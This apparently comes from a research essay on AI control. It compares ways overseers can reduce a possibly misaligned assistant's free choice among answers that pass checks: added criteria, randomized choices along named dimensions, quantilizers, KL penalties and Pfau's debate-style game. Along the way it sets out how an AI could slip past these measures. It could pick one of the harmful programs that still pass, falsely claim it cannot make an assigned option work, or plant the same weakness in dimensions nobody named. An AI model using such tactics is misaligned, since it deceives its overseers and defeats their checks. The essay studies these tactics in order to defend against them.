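Checking work fits this format well, because a question such as "What is the probability that this program handles every date in the records?" has one correct answer for each program. Choosing from a short list can fit too, if overseers ask how likely each option is to succeed and choose the one with the highest probability. But somebody has to write the options, and writing a program or research plan involves more free choice than any other part of the job.

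Bengio and colleagues' plan for scientific research shows the difficulty. The system maintains several theories, and an experiment is useful if its result is likely to show which one is right. There are too many possible experiments to ask the system about each one, so Bengio and colleagues would train a GFlowNet that proposes more informative experiments more often. This again samples according to a score, with the same drawbacks as before. They also warn that asking the system for plans of action could bring back some of the dangers of an AI with goals.

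A second copy of the system would reject experiments that might be dangerous or unethical. It would estimate the probability that a proposed experiment violates any plausible reading of the safety rules, and reject the experiment if that probability is too high. This could be a better verifier than those available now, but a verifier leaves open the choice among everything it accepts. The design is still a research plan, supported by arguments but not yet by tests of a complete system.

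### Adding criteria

Overseers could also reduce free choice by adding requirements. The commenter on *Unexploitable search* suggested rewarding measurable properties that tend to go with harmless answers and leave fewer answers to choose from. For a date module, these might include making no network connections and using as few outside libraries as possible.

Suppose 1,000 programs pass the tests and 20 of them are harmful. The table shows three criteria that each keep half of the harmless programs.

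| Share of harmful programs kept | Programs left | Harmful programs left | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 492 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 90% | 508 | 18 | 3.5% |

The bottom row could describe a rule that favors short programs, if honest programmers write longer ones to include safety checks. Even in the top row, an AI that chooses freely can always give one of the two harmful programs that remain. Its free choice has fallen only from about 10 bits to 9. A criterion that halves the set removes one bit, so removing all the free choice from a program with a thousand free bits would take a thousand such criteria.

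A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as taking the acceptable library that comes first alphabetically, would settle the choice sooner. The AI would no longer control the outcome, but every programmer would get the same library and any unreported flaw in it.

### Requiring variety along named dimensions

Overseers can make the important choices at random themselves, rather than leaving them to the assistant. They might list three libraries and two methods of reading dates, draw one of the six combinations, and tell the assistant to use it. Each library then comes up a third of the time, whatever the assistant prefers. This requires only a list of options for each choice, which is much shorter than a list of acceptable programs.

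The assistant could still claim that it can't make A or B work, and overseers would need some other way to check that claim. It can also still choose freely in every dimension that nobody named. For example, if the overseers randomize the library and the method, the assistant can still put the same weakness in every program's error messages.

The game between Alice and Bob could automatically find the dimensions along which answers differ, because each of Bob's prompts describes one. For a request to improve an algorithm, Pfau's example of a classifier is "Your solution must draw on paper X". He expects few answers to satisfy many such demands at once, so Alice would have to spread her answers out. But he thinks a lot depends on how much harm an AI can do by giving up a little visible reward. He says limiting this harm quickly would probably require some idea of which answers are dangerous,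 which suggests staying close to human imitation or another trusted source.

### How do the alternatives compare?

| Approach | What overseers must trust | Quality given up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for departing from human behavior | The people and the model that imitates them | Good answers that people would rarely give | Better play in chess and Go, but a language model learned a bad habit within its KL budget |
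| Quantilizer | The reference distribution and the random draw | The gap between the best answer and the average of the top share | A proof and mixed results on three simulated tasks |
| Questions with one correct answer | The training and the wording of the questions | Work that doesn't fit the format | Theoretical arguments |
| Added criteria | Whoever selects the criteria | Good answers that don't meet them | Informal arguments |
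| Variety along named dimensions | Whoever lists the dimensions | The cost of using weaker options equally often | An argument about an idealized game |

The KL penalty and the quantilizer still need a score, but they can work with a worse verifier than uniform sampling can. In the earlier example with 200 passing answers, a uniform draw was unacceptable half the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 10% that used that example's capable model as its reference would give an unacceptable answer at most 1% of the time. It would lose this advantage if the model were misaligned and favored harmful answers that pass.

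For work that trusted people can do themselves, a quantilizer over their answers therefore seems better than uniform sampling. For research beyond human ability, there may be no reference that is both trustworthy and good enough. Overseers would then have to rely more on random choices along named dimensions, or on something like the game.

The commenter also suggested combining several penalties in a weighted mixture, and Pfau agreed that a KL penalty would be worth having as well. He wanted a direct experimental comparison, but nobody seems to have published one comparing these approaches with each other or with uniform sampling.
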